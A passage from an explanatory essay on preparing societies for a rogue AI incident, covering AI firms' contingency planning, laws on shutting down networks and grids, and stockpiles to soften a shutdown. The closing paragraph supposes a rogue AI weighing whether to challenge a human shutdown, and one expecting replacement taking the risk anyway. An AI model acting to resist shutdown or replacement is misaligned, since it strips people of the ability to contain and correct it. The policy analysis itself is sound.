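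AI companies are also preparing for a disaster, but largely for its political consequences. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They expect a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and many industry insiders expect it within 6 to 12 months. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that follow. OpenAI said its exercises cover many scenarios that are "not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment.

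Such forecasts deserve some caution. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. But if the AI companies believe a blackout is likely, rehearsing with power companies and carriers would be more useful than rehearsing with lobbyists.

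### Who has the legal power

Most laws that let a government interfere with networks or electricity date from before anyone took rogue AI seriously, and they fit it badly.

| | Public networks | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president can close radio stations in a national emergency, but wired networks only in war or under threat of war | The energy secretary can give emergency orders for up to 15 days at a time, once the president has declared a grid emergency |
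| European Union | Each member state decides under its own law | National grid operators can disconnect customers to save the grid |
| Britain | A minister can have the regulator suspend or restrict a network | Ministers can make emergency regulations that last up to 30 days |

The US president's power over communications networks comes from the Communications Act of 1934. A president could probably use it to switch off mobile masts during a rogue AI incident, because masts are radio stations, which the Act allows a president to close in a national emergency. Closing the fibre networks that carry most internet traffic requires a state or threat of war, which would be hard to establish if no country had sent the AI. No court has decided how the Act applies to the modern internet.

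The Federal Power Act covers malicious electronic attacks on the grid, but orders under it must protect or restore the grid's reliability. Shutting down a healthy grid to cut off an AI's power would do nearly the opposite. Water is mostly a local matter, although the Environmental Protection Agency can step in if an attack endangers drinking water and neither state nor local authorities have acted.

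A president might give the order anyway and argue about the law later. Courts sometimes stop this, as in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect their systems, but it can only advise private utilities, which is why CI Fortify is voluntary. When the AI Kill Switch Act was proposed, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that it would let federal authorities halt AI models. The act would give them no new control over networks or power stations.

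No EU institution could order a shutdown of Europe's networks, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its 27 member states. EU cybersecurity law requires each state to have an authority that can give binding instructions to important energy, water and telecommunications companies. Carriers may also block traffic on their own initiative for as long as necessary to protect their networks. The European Commission has more direct power over the AI itself. Under the AI Act, it can ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine developers that refuse. These measures would not reach copies on hijacked computers.

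Britain's law is simpler. The Communications Act 2003 lets a minister act through the regulator, Ofcom, to protect public safety or national security. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows sweeping temporary regulations when existing laws are not enough to deal with a threat of serious damage to human welfare, including disruption to supplies of food, water or energy. Parliament must approve them within seven days. This combination of speed, short duration and a quick vote looks like a good model for other countries. But ministers did not use the 2004 Act even during the Covid pandemic, so officials have little experience of it.

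Legal power is also useless if the people who receive the order don't know how to carry it out, or fear that customers will sue them for obeying. A better law would name the official who can order each measure, and a deputy if that official can't be reached. It would also set an expiry date for each order and specify who compensates the people harmed. An order to cut off a region's network might expire after 24 hours unless a second official renewed it, whereas a power shutdown should need the head of government's approval from the start.

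### Stocks of food, medicine and fuel

Leaders will, and should, hesitate to order a shutdown if they expect it to kill many people. Gruetzemacher therefore wants societies to prepare for the harm that containment would do, as well as for the AI. Preparation reduces *C* in the formula. If stocks and backup systems cut the cost of the invented power shutdown from $600 billion to $150 billion, the required probability would fall from 30 per cent to 7.5 per cent. The single alarm that meant an 8.3 per cent chance of a real threat would then be just enough to justify the shutdown.

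A government that has prepared for a shutdown may order one too readily. At a threshold of 8.3 per cent, 11 in every 12 shutdowns would be false alarms. Preparation is a reason to lower the threshold somewhat, but a second check is still needed.

Food is probably the easiest place to start. A person needs about 2,100 calories a day, which 600 grams of dry rice or flour can supply, so two weeks' supply weighs 8.4 kilograms. Supplying 340 million Americans would take about 2.9 million tonnes. At an assumed dollar a kilogram, the food would cost about $2.9 billion, less than half of one per cent of the invented cost of the shutdown. Storage would cost extra, and people would need some way to cook.

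At least some emergency food should be in people's homes, because a central warehouse is of little use if the lorries have no diesel and the shops cannot take payment. In 2025 the European Commission urged households to be able to manage for 72 hours, which would cover a short network cut but not a week without power. Switzerland goes much further by requiring companies to hold several months' supply of staple foods, fuels and important medicines. Gruetzemacher complains that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. The Swiss stocks exist for more ordinary shortages, but they would help here too.

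Medicines are harder because some patients cannot wait. Many people collect a month's supply at a time, so on average they have about two weeks' worth left when a shutdown begins. Letting people with chronic illnesses keep an extra month's supply would protect most of them. It would not help dialysis patients, whose treatment takes electricity and a lot of clean water several times a week. Hospitals and dialysis centres would need generators and a guaranteed share of the fuel.

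Most members of the International Energy Agency have to hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, but much of that is crude oil in large depots. Refineries have to process it, and petrol stations need electricity to pump the fuel. A government planning for a power shutdown should therefore keep finished diesel close to hospitals and waterworks, with hand pumps or generators to get it out of the tanks. Gruetzemacher adds that losing natural gas in midwinter could be especially dangerous in cold countries.

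Gruetzemacher also hopes that preparation would deter an AI. If it knew that people could survive a shutdown, it would have to take the threat of one seriously and might decide not to challenge them. This is speculative. Nobody knows how such an AI would weigh its chances, and one that expected its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway. The stocks would still be useful in storms, earthquakes and wars, so they would be easier to justify to taxpayers than equipment useful only against a rogue AI.
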